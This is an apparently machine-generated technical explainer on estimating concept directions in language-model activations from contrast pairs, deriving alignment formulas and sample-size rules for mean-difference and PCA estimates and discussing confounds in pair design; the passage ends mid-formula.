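# How many contrast examples it takes to recover a concept direction from model activations

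## Concept directions, contrast pairs and the noise model

A concept direction is a vector inside a language model that researchers take to stand for a concept, such as honesty, refusal or positive sentiment. They estimate it from texts that show the concept and texts that lack it, then use it to detect the concept while the model runs or to push the model's output towards or away from it. Examples can be scarce. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) consider a developer who wants to catch rare misbehaviour and has thousands of records of normal conduct but only a handful of misbehaviour. Whether a handful is enough depends on how long the vectors are, how strongly the concept shows in them, and what else varies from example to example. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026)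 frames the question practically, as whether an independent sample of texts would yield a similar vector.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer updates this list, mixing in information from the surrounding text. An activation is the list at one layer and one token position, a vector of d numbers. In Llama 2-7B-Chat, a 32-layer model from Meta that much of the steering literature uses, d is 4,096 (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*).

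Calling a concept a direction means claiming that texts with more of the concept have activations further along one fixed line through activation space, whatever else the texts are about. If u is a vector of length 1 along that line and a is an activation, the projection u·a (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) measures how much of the concept is present.

A probe reads a concept using a direction θ and a threshold, and it flags a text when the score θ·a passes the threshold. To steer a model with a vector v while it generates text, researchers replace a with a + λv at a chosen layer, where the number λ sets the strength and sign of the change. A direction that reads a concept well does not necessarily change it well. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) treats measurement and intervention as separate claims and notes that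 the proofs connecting them cover only a model's last layer. Most probing and steering happens in the middle layers.

The linear picture is an approximation. Lee and colleagues list studies which found that models represent the days of the week on a circle and the numbers in two-digit addition on a spiral. Whether a concept looks linear also depends on how researchers define it. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes that distinguished black from white stones reached 62–75% accuracy, while probes that distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" reached 99%. Braun calls the claim that all concepts are clean directions "almost certainly false" for today's kind of language model, but finds ample evidence that some are close to it. The calculations below assume such a concept and estimate how well its direction can be recovered from a finite sample.

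### A contrast pair

Researchers usually use contrast pairs, two inputs meant to differ only in the concept of interest. Braun's examples are multiple-choice questions, and one set concerns short-sightedness, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. One question offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars now. The positive input is the question followed by "Answer: (B", and the negative input is the same question followed by "Answer: (A". Braun runs the model on both and records the layer 13 activation at the answer letter. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* instead pairs a pleased message with an annoyed message on the same topic.

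The pair difference is the positive activation minus the negative one. The subtraction cancels much of what the two inputs share (the question, the sums of money, the layout). It leaves the concept plus anything else that changed, which in the example includes the letter. One pair is not enough to separate the concept from those other changes. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) illustrates this with "king" and "queen", which may stand for male and female, but equally for words starting with k and words starting with q, or for neighbouring cards in a deck.

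Over many pairs, the accidental differences average out and the part common to all pairs remains. The concept shift, μ, is the average difference over the whole population of such pairs, and its direction is the one to recover. A side effect that recurs in every pair becomes part of μ, and adding more pairs won't remove it. For example, if (B) were always the short-sighted answer, μ would also include the difference between the answer letters.

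### The mean difference and PCA

Write δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ for the pair differences from n pairs. The mean difference is their average:

μ̂ = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ) / n

Subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one gives exactly the same vector, so the formula also works for examples without partners and for classes of unequal size. Braun's steering vector is this difference of means, and a mean-difference probe uses it as θ. Im and Li (2025) offer a justification for using it in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*. Adding the population mean difference to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in average squared distance, than adding any other fixed vector. This holds for any distribution with a finite mean and variance, but a short distance between activations does not guarantee the desired behaviour.

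Principal component analysis (PCA) returns the direction of greatest variance. In its uncentred form, it finds the vector u of length 1 that maximises

[(u·δ₁)² + (u·δ₂)² + … + (u·δₙ)²] / n

The solution is the top eigenvector of the d × d matrix formed by averaging the products δᵢδᵢᵀ, which is the direction that this matrix stretches most. Centred PCA does the same after subtracting the mean difference from every δᵢ.

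An ideal case described by Im and Li shows the effect of that subtraction. In it, every positive activation equals its negative partner plus one constant vector. The mean difference returns that vector exactly. Uncentred PCA returns its direction up to sign, since u and −u score the same, and the labels are needed to determine which end is positive. Centred PCA returns nothing useful, because every pair difference is zero after centring. Some researchers instead pool the activations of both classes and run centred PCA on those. The gap between the classes then counts as variance, but it competes with every other difference between the texts.

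### Signal and noise

Real pair differences scatter. The model for everything that follows is

δᵢ = μ + εᵢ

where the noise εᵢ averages to zero and is independent from one pair to the next. To begin with, the noise has the same variance σ² in each of the d coordinates and no correlation between coordinates, so that it is equally large in every direction. Noise in real activations is far less even, which can mislead PCA and can make the best classifying direction differ from the concept shift. Even noise is still the place to start, since one number then captures the signal strength:

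s = ‖μ‖² / σ²

Here ‖μ‖ is the length of the concept shift. Under this model the average of (u·δ)² is (u·μ)² + σ², which is largest when u points along μ, so the first component of uncentred PCA estimates the direction of μ. Centring removes the (u·μ)² term and leaves σ², which is the same for every u.

The number of pairs enters through the dimension-to-sample ratio, γ = d/n. With 4,096 dimensions and 100 pairs, γ is about 41.

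Alignment, the cosine between the estimated and true directions, measures how accurate the estimate is. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and 0 for an orthogonal one. Values in between are easy to misjudge. A steering vector of length L with alignment 0.9 moves the activation by 0.9L along the concept direction and by about 0.44L orthogonal to it. At an alignment of 0.7, the two movements are about equal.

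The last quantity is the single-pair cosine, c: the typical cosine between one pair difference and the concept shift. It follows from the model in a few steps. The dot product of δ and μ is ‖μ‖² + ε·μ, and the second term averages to zero, which leaves ‖μ‖². The squared length of δ is about ‖μ‖² + dσ², because each of the d coordinates contributes σ² of noise. The cosine is the dot product over the product of the two lengths, so its square is

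c² = ‖μ‖⁴ / [‖μ‖² (‖μ‖² + dσ²)] = s / (s + d)

after dividing above and below by ‖μ‖²σ². Turned round, s = d·c²/(1 − c²), so anyone who can measure c can work out s.

*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) measures quantities closely related to both numbers. It divides the squared length of the mean difference by the total variance within the two classes. If the noise is even and the members of a pair are otherwise independent, the population value of this ratio is s/d. The paper also computes the average cosine between the pair differences and the mean difference. This average is an empirical proxy for c, but it is somewhat too high in small samples because the mean includes each pair being compared with it.

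To see what these measures track, they built artificial activations with a known concept direction hidden among other features, in 512 to 5,120 dimensions, and drew 400 pairs for each setting. Both measures ranked the settings in nearly the same order as the true alignment did, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.90 (1 would mean an identical order). The noise in this test was a mixture of 20 to 120 randomly chosen features rather than the even noise of the model, so the usefulness of s and c does not seem to depend on that assumption. However, the test cannot show how alignment grows with n, because every setting used 400 pairs.

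In a real model, the agreement between pairs varies widely by concept. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. The pair differences pointed largely the same way as their mean for the behaviours that responded best to steering, but scattered for those that responded worst, with some at right angles to the mean.

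### Why high dimension hurts

If a concept shift is 4.2σ long and we average 100 pairs, the noise in each coordinate falls by a factor of √100, from σ to 0.1σ. Squared errors add across the 4,096 coordinates, so the error vector has a squared length of about 4,096 × 0.01σ², or 41σ², and a length of about 6.4σ. The estimate therefore contains more error than signal, even though each coordinate is off by only about 0.1σ. In general, the squared length of the error is dσ²/n = γσ², so it depends on the ratio of dimensions to pairs, γ = d/n, and not on the number of pairs alone.

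The same arithmetic makes the error predictable. The squared length of the noise in one pair difference is a sum of thousands of small terms, and with bell-shaped noise it rarely strays more than a few per cent from its average. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe it as a blessing of high dimension. Under this model the pair differences already have nearly equal lengths, so rescaling them to equal length before averaging should change little. Nguyen and Leng treat the directions of the pair differences as random draws scattered symmetrically around the concept direction. The most likely centre they derive is the same rescaled average.

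High dimension also changes what counts as a small cosine, because two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Minimizing Hyperspherical Energy* (2019) shows that the cosine between two random directions in d dimensions, multiplied by √d, approaches a standard bell curve as d grows. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016 in size, and only roughly 1 in 700 random pairs has a cosine above 0.05 or below −0.05. A cosine of 0.07, which would be negligible in two or three dimensions, is more than four times the typical size expected by chance in 4,096.

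### Two cases for later calculations

Two cases, both with d = 4,096, will carry the numbers from here on.

In the weak case, the class means lie ‖μ‖ = 6τ apart, where τ is the within-class standard deviation, the same in every coordinate. The two members of a pair are independent apart from the concept, so subtracting their activations doubles the variance. This gives σ² = 2τ² and s = 36/2 = 18. The single-pair cosine is √(18/4,114), or about 0.07.

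"Weak" describes the pair differences, each of which gives very little information about the concept's direction. The concept can still be almost perfectly readable once that direction is known. With Gaussian noise, a probe along the true direction with its threshold halfway between the means would misclassify only about one text in 700.

The strong case instead starts from a cosine of c = 0.2, which gives s = 4,096 × 0.04/0.96, or about 171. Using better-matched pairs is one way to reach this value. If the members of a pair share part of their within-class variation, with correlation ρ, subtracting one from the other cancels that part and reduces σ² to 2τ²(1 − ρ). For classes 6 standard deviations apart, s would then reach 171 when ρ is about 0.89.

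| | Weak case | Strong case |
|---|---|---|
| Signal strength, s | 18 | 171 |
| Single-pair cosine, c | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Length of the concept shift | 4.2σ | 13.1σ |
| Typical length of the noise in one pair difference | 64σ | 64σ |
| Noise length over shift length | 15 | 4.9 |

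## Choosing the contrast pairs

The choice of pairs determines both how much random noise averaging has to remove and which side effects it leaves in the estimate.

### How pairing reduces noise

Let U be the activation of the positive member of a pair and V the activation of the negative member. A covariance matrix lists how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. For a difference, it is

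Cov(U − V) = Cov(U) + Cov(V) − Cov(U, V) − Cov(V, U)

*When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (Razdan and Balamurugan, 2026) uses this identity to explain why the variation within one class does not determine the variation of pair differences. The identity comes from multiplying out (u − v)(u − v)ᵀ, where u and v are the deviations of the two activations from their class means, and averaging the four products.

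For two unrelated texts the last two terms are zero and the noise simply adds up. When both members contain the same question, the last two terms subtract the variation they share. With within-class variance τ² in every coordinate, and correlation ρ between matching coordinates of U and V only, the identity yields the formula behind the strong case:

σ² = τ² + τ² − 2ρτ² = 2(1 − ρ)τ²

The squared error of the mean difference is dσ²/n, so the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1 − ρ.

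| Correlation within pairs, ρ | Noise variance of a pair difference | Pairs that match 500 unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2τ² | 500 |
| 0.5 | τ² | 250 |
| 0.8 | 0.4τ² | 100 |
| 0.9 | 0.2τ² | 50 |

At ρ = 0.8, pairing reduces the number of pairs needed by 80%. In the weak case, it would raise the signal strength from 18 to 90 and the single-pair cosine from 0.07 to about 0.15.

When the direction is computed as a mean difference, collecting matched texts reduces the number of examples needed even if the pairs are later shuffled, because the calculation uses only the two class averages. Shuffling does make the individual pair differences vary more, so a single-pair cosine measured on shuffled pairs is too low and leads to an overestimate of the sample size needed. Uncentred PCA uses the individual differences, so shuffling can change the direction it finds.

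A single ρ is a simplification. For example, matching pairs on topic should mostly remove variation along topic directions. Razdan and Balamurugan compared pair differences with positive activations for seven traits, including sycophancy and humour, in three models. In all 21 comparisons, the pair differences were spread over more directions than the positive activations. This is consistent with subtraction removing a few large shared directions. However, they measured the spread after applying a filter that compresses the largest variances, so a general rise in variance would look much the same.

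Their dataset also shows how easy it is to overcount pairs. Each trait has five pairs of opposing instructions, each used with the same twenty questions, which makes 100 pair differences but only five wordings. Suppose wording accounts for a tenth of the noise variance σ². The wording noise averages over five draws and the rest over 100, so the variance of the mean is (0.1/5 + 0.9/100)σ² = 0.029σ², about the same as for 34 independent pairs. Adding questions could never raise that figure above 50, but adding wordings could.

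### What pairing does not remove

To see what a recurring side effect costs, split the concept shift μ into two parts:

μ = μ₀ + b

where μ₀ is the shift that the concept alone would cause and b is the shift from a confound, a feature that differs systematically between positive and negative examples. With unlimited data the mean difference converges to μ₀ + b. If b is orthogonal to μ₀ and k times as long, the alignment with the concept's own direction converges to

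‖μ₀‖ / ‖μ₀ + b‖ = 1 / √(1 + k²)

A confound half as long as the concept's shift (k = 0.5) therefore limits alignment to 1/√1.25, or 0.89. The limit is 0.71 for a confound of equal length and 0.97 for one a quarter as long.

This is bias, so it stays the same size as n grows. The squared sampling error, dσ²/n, falls with n, and for k = 0.5 it equals the squared bias, ‖b‖², at n = 4d/s, with s calculated from the concept's own shift. That is about 910 pairs in the weak case and 96 in the strong case. Beyond that point most of the error comes from the confound, and better-matched pairs only make this happen at a smaller n. Two teams that used the same flawed template on separate samples would get nearly identical vectors with the same error.

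### Common confounds

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) treats constructing the contrast as a central problem in steering. It lists length, syntax, lexical overlap, answer format and task framing as accidental differences between positive and negative prompts. Answer letters and topics can also differ by accident.

| Confound | How it can arise | Design choice against it |
|---|---|---|
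| Length | Refusals are shorter than helpful answers | Limit the length gap within each pair |
| Syntax and wording | Every negative prompt adds "not" | Write several templates, with the negation on either side |
| Answer letter | (B) is always the short-sighted option | Swap the letters in exactly half the pairs |
| Format | Positives are multiple-choice, negatives free text | Use one format within a pair and several across the dataset |
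| Topic | More positives than negatives concern money | Keep the topic fixed within a pair, or give both classes the same mix |

Swapping letters works because the letter then adds +b to half the pair differences and −b to the other half, which cancel if the split is exact. If a coin toss decides the order in each pair, the typical remainder is ‖b‖/√n, or a tenth of the original confound at 100 pairs. A 60–40 split leaves a fifth of the confound at any sample size. Even with an exact split, the letter makes individual differences vary along one direction, which affects PCA more than the mean. Cancellation also assumes that the letter has the same effect whichever answer it labels. Braun cites earlier work in which a model's preference for particular answer tokens partly explained unreliable steering, even though the training data were balanced.

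The arithmetic for topics is similar. If 60% of the positive texts and 40% of the negative texts are about finance, the mean difference includes a fifth of the shift between finance and other topics. If that shift is twice as long as the concept's, k is 0.4 and the ceiling is 0.93. The classes can differ in size as long as they have the same mix of topics.

*AutoLexSteer* builds several of these precautions into its prompts. To find a direction from "treasury" to "bank", it asks the model to guess a word from four clues. The positive prompt uses money, finance, teller and account, and the negative prompt uses money, finance, bonds and reserve. The two shared clues hold the subject constant. Wang and colleagues generate 500 such pairs for each pair of words and discard those that name or nearly name the answer, those whose lists differ in length by more than two tokens, and near-duplicates,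 which would inflate the apparent sample size. They also require a probe to separate the positive and negative lists with an AUROC of at least 0.70 (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one). About 130 of the 500 pairs remain.

The AUROC requirement ensures that the lists differ inside the model, but a confound would meet it as easily as the concept. The vectors' effect on unrelated prompts, where they should do nothing, is better evidence that the lists differ for the right reason. On Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues compared their refusal and honesty vectors with vectors made from ordinary multiple-choice pairs. Theirs steered more strongly on relevant prompts, scoring 1.66 against 1.36 for refusal on a scale from 0 to 2. On unrelated prompts, where refusing would be a mistake, their refusal vector scored 0.28 against 0.58. Cleaner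 pairs should reduce this spillover, but the two recipes differ in many ways, so the gain may not come from cleaner pairs alone.

Even when the labels are correct, the direction can depend on how the questions were selected. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes two steering vectors, each the average of 80 correct-minus-wrong differences. The labels had the same orientation in both, but the questions came from differently selected pools, and the resulting directions differed.

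### Seven prompt types for the same behaviours

Braun tested how much prompt design matters, using the 36 behaviour datasets and Llama 2-7B-Chat. The prompts varied in whether they ended with the answer already filled in, began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and included five worked examples. A question with none of these gives no contrast, which leaves seven combinations. Braun computed a mean difference vector from 250 pairs for each dataset and prompt type, then tested every vector on 500 new questions in one standard format.

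| Prompt types compared | Cosine between their vectors |
|---|---|
| All seven | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| The four with the answer filled in | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| The three without it | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Filled-in answer plus an instruction, examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |

Sampling error cannot explain the low values, because with 200 or more pairs, vectors from repeated samples of the same prompt type had cosines above 0.99. Part of the gap arises because Braun recorded activations at the answer letter when the prompt supplied one and at the end of the prompt otherwise. The model was therefore about to write the bracket after the answer in the first case and to choose an answer in the second.

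The vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well. Every prompt type raised the model's average preference for the target answer, but each also lowered it on between 29% and 43% of individual questions. A behaviour that was easy to steer with one prompt type was usually easy to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the reliability of steering depends mainly on how the model represents the behaviour, and that different prompts give different linear approximations of that representation.

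Equal steering is weak evidence of equal alignment, though, because a long, poorly aligned vector can push as far along the concept direction as a short, accurate one. The test also measured only the change in the gap between the model's scores for two answer tokens, and vectors can differ in many ways without affecting that gap. The per-question effects of different prompt types were sometimes negatively correlated, which would be surprising if the vectors were interchangeable. These results come from one model, and the test format may have favoured vectors from prompts with a filled-in answer.

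Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, go further and argue that steering behaviour cannot single out a direction even in principle. If some directions have no effect on later layers, adding them to a steering vector leaves the output unchanged. In their experiments, adding random orthogonal vectors barely altered how automatic classifiers rated the output for traits such as formality and politeness. Their check of the model's next-token scores supports the claim less well, because an orthogonal vector as long as the steering vector moved those scores 85–105% as far as steering did in Qwen2.5-3B, and 54–84% as far in Llama-3.1-8B. The outputs did change, but the classifiers mostly failed to detect it. The results still support the practical warning that similar steering scores do not show that two vectors represent the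 same thing.

Agreement among the pair differences can also be misleading. Braun's vectors stabilized with fewer pairs when the prompts included instructions. If every positive prompt opens with the same instruction, its wording adds the same shift to every pair difference, and this confound can make the estimate look more stable.

### Shared and context-specific directions

One response is to model the disagreement between contexts. *Extracting Representations in LLMs Robust to Distribution Shifts* (ICLR 2026) introduces CARE (Context-Aided Representation Extraction), which splits a concept's representation into an invariant direction, common to all environments, and further directions specific to each environment, such as a dataset or a style of prompt. The paper tests CARE on subject–verb agreement and harmful-prompt detection, using datasets where the concept's labels were deliberately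 correlated, to varying degrees, with features of the environment. CARE's directions remained reliable for both measuring and changing the concept when the data shifted. The fitted model also indicates whether a concept needs one direction or several.

Mean-difference vectors from two environments can have a low cosine with each other and still align more closely with the direction they share. As a simplified model, suppose each vector is the sum of a shared shift and an environment-specific shift k times as long, and the specific shifts are orthogonal to the shared one and to each other. The cosine between two such vectors is then 1/(1 + k²), and each vector's cosine with the shared direction is the square root of that, 1/√(1 + k²). Averaging the vectors from m environments raises the cosine with the shared direction to 1/√(1 + k²/m).

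Wang and colleagues built vectors towards one target word from different starting words, and the vectors had cosines of around 0.3 to 0.4 with each other. With a cosine of 0.35, the calculation above would give each vector an alignment of 0.59 with the shared part, and an average of five an alignment of 0.85. The average of five steered better than a single vector, scoring 1.46 against 1.28 on prompts that already suggested the target word. It also had some effect on related starting words not used to build it. The calculation attributes all the disagreement between vectors to their starting words, but sampling error from about 130 pairs per vector would also lower the cosines.

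Neither CARE nor averaging can remove a confound present in every environment. If (B) marks the short-sighted answer in all the datasets, the shared direction will also encode the letter.

For some concepts, the part of the direction shared across contexts may be small. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, studied function vectors, which sum the outputs of the components that most affect a model's performance on a task shown by examples. Function vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple-choice questions. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) examines the direction that would most promote words related to a concept at a given point in a text. For most of the models tested, the directions for one concept in different contexts had cosines below 0.2, though they were more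 alike than the directions for different concepts. Neither kind of vector is a mean difference, so the figures do not carry over directly, but they suggest that many concepts probably have no single direction that works in every context.

The "true" direction therefore depends on the population of pairs, and choosing that population means deciding where the vector has to work. Opiełka and colleagues found that function vectors steered best when they were used in the same format they were extracted from. Vectors built from components that represent a concept consistently across formats did better when the question type or language changed. If a probe will only read multiple-choice answers, the pairs should be in that format, with the letters swapped. For use across formats, the two examples in each pair should be closely matched, and the pairs should vary as much as possible.

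## How many pairs a mean difference needs

In the weak case with 100 pairs, the mean difference is the sum of a concept shift 4.2σ long and leftover noise 6.4σ long. In 4,096 dimensions the noise is almost perpendicular to the shift, so by Pythagoras the mean difference has length √(4.2² + 6.4²)σ, or about 7.7σ. Its alignment with the concept is therefore 4.2/7.7, or about 0.55. The same calculation works for any number of pairs.

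### The alignment formula

The mean difference is μ̂ = μ + ε̄, where ε̄ is the average of n independent noise vectors and has an expected squared length of dσ²/n, or γσ². Write A for the alignment:

A = (μ̂·μ) / (‖μ̂‖ ‖μ‖)

The dot product in the numerator is ‖μ‖² + ε̄·μ. The second term has mean zero and standard deviation σ‖μ‖/√n, which is 1/√(ns) times the first term. Even with ten pairs in the weak case, that ratio is only 7%, so the numerator is roughly ‖μ‖².

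The squared length of the estimate is ‖μ‖² + 2ε̄·μ + ‖ε̄‖². The middle term again averages zero, and concentration of measure keeps the last term close to γσ². Squaring A then gives

A² ≈ ‖μ‖⁴ / [‖μ‖² (‖μ‖² + γσ²)] = s / (s + γ)

after dividing above and below by ‖μ‖²σ². With a single pair, γ equals d and the formula reduces to c² = s/(s + d), as it should.

A second form is easier to use. Let t = d/s, the squared length of the noise in one pair difference divided by the squared length of the concept shift. Then

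A² ≈ n / (n + t)

t is about 228 in the weak case and 24 in the strong case. When n equals t, the averaged noise has the same length as the shift, and the alignment is 0.71.

### What each extra pair adds

In the formula, alignment rises from the first pair onwards, with no threshold, and A² rises fastest at the start. While n is far below t, the alignment is about c√n, so four pairs give about twice the alignment of one. PCA on the same pair differences has a threshold, below which its first component is nearly useless.

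| Pairs, n | Dimension-to-sample ratio, γ | Alignment, weak case | Alignment, strong case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 410 | 0.205 | 0.542 |
| 50 | 82 | 0.424 | 0.822 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.684 | 0.945 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 | 0.903 | 0.988 |

With even noise, the results from individual samples stay close to these values. Ten pairs in the weak case would typically give a result within about 0.015 of 0.205, and results vary less with larger samples. The last row shows that a mean difference can work well with far fewer pairs than dimensions.

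Each added pair reduces the shortfall 1 − A² by less than the one before. The shortfall equals t/(n + t), which is close to t/n once n is large, so halving it takes about twice as many pairs.

The estimate also gets shorter as n grows, because its squared length is ‖μ‖² + γσ². In the weak case, its length falls from about 20.7σ with ten pairs to 6.2σ with 200, approaching the true 4.2σ. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports this pattern in steering experiments that varied the number of contrast examples and tested steering strengths from 1 to 10. The raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the dataset grew, yet steering improved. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low strengths, while those from larger datasets kept improving as the strength rose.

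The formula suggests why turning up the strength does more damage with a small-sample vector before the concept has moved very far. The part of the estimate along the concept has an expected length of ‖μ‖ at any sample size, and only the sideways part shrinks as pairs are added. In the weak case, a vector from ten pairs moves an activation 4.8 units sideways for every unit along the concept, while a vector from 1,000 pairs moves it about half a unit sideways.

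The paper advises collecting more examples rather than looking for positives and negatives that differ as much as possible. This is good advice if "differ" refers to the raw length of the difference, which noise inflates. But when pairs differ more in the concept and no more in anything else, c is larger and fewer pairs are needed.

### A sample-size rule

Solving A² = n/(n + t) for n, and using t = (1 − c²)/c², gives the number of pairs for a target alignment A:

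n = [(1 − c²) / c²] · [A² / (1 − A²)]

The dimension, the noise variance and the length of the shift have all dropped out. Only the single-pair cosine remains.

| Single-pair cosine, c | t | Pairs for A = 0.9 | Pairs for A = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 43 | 185 | 402 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 43 | 94 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 13 | 28 |

The second factor in the rule is 4.3 for a target alignment of 0.9, 9.3 for 0.95 and 49 for 0.99. At c = 0.3, raising the target from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the number of pairs needed from 94 to about 500. The first factor is close to 1/c² when c is small, so halving c roughly quadruples the number of pairs. An alignment of 0.9 takes about 970 pairs in the weak case and about 102 in the strong case.

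All of these figures refer to alignment with μ, which includes any confound that the pairs share.

### Measuring the single-pair cosine

The obvious way to measure c is to average the cosines between the pair differences and their mean. Braun and colleagues use this average as their measure of directional agreement. It overestimates c in small samples, by an amount that the model predicts. The dot product of δᵢ with μ̂ includes δᵢ·δᵢ/n, and this adds dσ²/n of pure noise to the expected value. Dividing by the two lengths as before gives

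average cosine with the mean ≈ c √(1 + t/n)

Even if there were no concept, this average would be about 1/√n, so ten pairs of noise produce an apparent c of 0.32. In the weak case, 50 pairs would give an average of 0.16 when the true c is 0.07, and the rule would recommend about 170 pairs when 970 are needed.

Comparing different pair differences with each other avoids the problem. When i and j are different pairs, their noise is independent and the average of δᵢ·δⱼ is ‖μ‖². Each pair difference has a squared length of about ‖μ‖² + dσ², so

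average of cos(δᵢ, δⱼ) over i ≠ j ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + dσ²) = c²

If p is this average, then t is (1 − p)/p, which goes straight into the rule. This estimate avoids the self-comparison bias but assumes that the pair differences have similar lengths. If they don't, it is safer to average the dot products and the squared lengths separately, then divide the first average by the second. The statistic in *A two-sample test for high-dimensional data with applications to gene-set testing* (2010), which tests whether two high-dimensional samples have equal means, also leaves out the product of each observation with itself.

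You can also estimate c from a published average cosine with the mean. If that average is q over n pairs, c² is approximately (nq² − 1)/(n − 1).

A small pilot sample can be enough to estimate how many pairs are needed, even if it is too small to recover the direction itself. With even noise and 20 pairs in the weak case, p would be about 0.0044 with a standard error of 0.0012. Within one standard error, an alignment of 0.9 would then require roughly 760 to 1,340 pairs. The direction estimated from the 20 pilot pairs would have an alignment of only 0.28. However, p is much less precise when the noise lies mostly in a few directions, and an average near or below zero means only that the pilot was too small or the signal too weak to measure.

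In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) computed this average at every layer for 20 concepts to decide where to steer. The average varied by layer and concept, and steering tended to work best in the layers where it was high. Across three models, searching only the 15 layers with the highest average cut the trials needed to get within 5% of the best result from 13.7 to 8.2, with little change in the best result itself.

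They measured agreement at the last token of the prompt but built the steering vectors from activations averaged over the model's response. For some concepts, the two sets of activations had largely unrelated patterns of agreement across layers. The c used to calculate a sample size should therefore come from the same layer and token positions as the vector.

Their data also show how dependence between pairs can distort the estimate. Each concept had five pairs of opposing prompts, each used with the same 100 questions, which makes 500 pair differences and 124,750 comparisons between them. About 20% of the comparisons involve the same prompt wording and 0.8% the same question. Suppose the true c is 0.2 and wording accounts for a tenth of the noise. Comparisons with the same wording would then average about 0.136 instead of 0.04, and the overall average would be 0.059, giving an estimated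 c of 0.24. Using only comparisons that share neither wording nor question removes this error.

The excluded comparisons are still useful for deciding what to collect next. If pair differences agree within a question but not across questions, most of the noise comes from the questions, and new questions will help more than new wordings. Robertson and colleagues measured this by dividing the agreement within questions by the overall agreement. Concepts with higher scores tended to steer less well even after a long search (a correlation of −0.46). More questions would give a more precise estimate of the average direction for such a concept, but that direction may still suit few individual questions.

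### Uneven noise

When the noise is uneven, let Σ be its covariance matrix for a pair difference. Its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the variances of all d coordinates, and the expected squared length of the averaged noise is tr(Σ)/n whatever the shape of the noise. Replacing dσ² with the trace gives

A² ≈ ‖μ‖² / (‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n)

Now t is tr(Σ)/‖μ‖². It still equals (1 − c²)/c², so the sample-size rule and the measurement of c carry over unchanged.

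The approximation gets worse, though, because the averaged noise no longer has a predictable length. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of its squared length, as a fraction of the average, is

√(2 tr(Σ²)) / tr(Σ)

This is 2.2% for even noise in 4,096 dimensions. If a single direction holds half of the variance, it is 71%.

When n = t, the formula predicts an alignment of 0.71. If a single direction orthogonal to the concept carries half the variance, the alignment is 1/√(1.5 + 0.5z²), where z is drawn from a standard normal distribution. A sample with z near 0 reaches 0.82, while one sample in 20 falls below about 0.54. Two teams with equally large samples from the same population could therefore get vectors of quite different quality.

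The formula errs the other way when much of the noise lies along the concept direction, for example because some texts are much angrier than others. This noise adds to the trace, but it mostly changes the estimate's length rather than its direction.

The lengths of the pair differences don't reliably show whether most of the noise lies in one direction. In Braun's data from Llama 2-7B-Chat, the lengths had a roughly bell-shaped distribution for all 36 behaviours, with a small spread relative to their average. That would be surprising if one Gaussian direction held most of the noise. But swapped answer letters can put a large variance in one direction while leaving the lengths almost equal.

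### Unequal classes

Positive examples are often the scarce ones. Suppose there are n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, all independent, with within-class variance τ² in every coordinate. The errors of the two class means add up, so the expected squared length of the noise is dτ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋), and

A² ≈ ‖μ‖² / [‖μ‖² + dτ²(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)]

With equal classes of size n this is the earlier formula, since σ² = 2τ². With unlimited negatives, 1/n₋ vanishes and 1/n₊ remains. Compared with equal classes, extra negatives can therefore at most halve the squared noise, which is worth as much as doubling the number of pairs. For the weak case with 20 positives:

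| Negatives | Squared noise relative to equal classes | Equivalent number of unrelated pairs | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 20 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 60% | 33 | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 51% | 39 | 0.38 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 40 | 0.39 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few negatives per positive. If the classes differ in variance, each term uses its own class's variance, and extra negatives help even less when the positive class is the more variable one.

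Using one matched negative for each positive gives a squared noise of 2(1 − ρ)dτ²/n₊, where ρ is again the correlation within pairs. This is lower than the squared noise with an unlimited supply of unrelated negatives whenever ρ is above 0.5. At ρ = 0.8, 20 matched pairs would reach an alignment of 0.55 in the weak case. A developer with few positives may therefore gain more by writing a closely matched negative for each one than by adding thousands of ordinary records.

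Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, studied the case with a fixed set of positives in detail. A concept activation vector is a direction that separates examples of a concept, such as pictures of stripes, from random examples. It usually comes from a linear classifier, but a difference of means also works. Wenkmann and Garreau held the concept examples fixed and let the number of random examples, N, grow. For the difference of means, they proved that the variance of the vector, summed over coordinates, is exactly

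tr(Σ_z) / N

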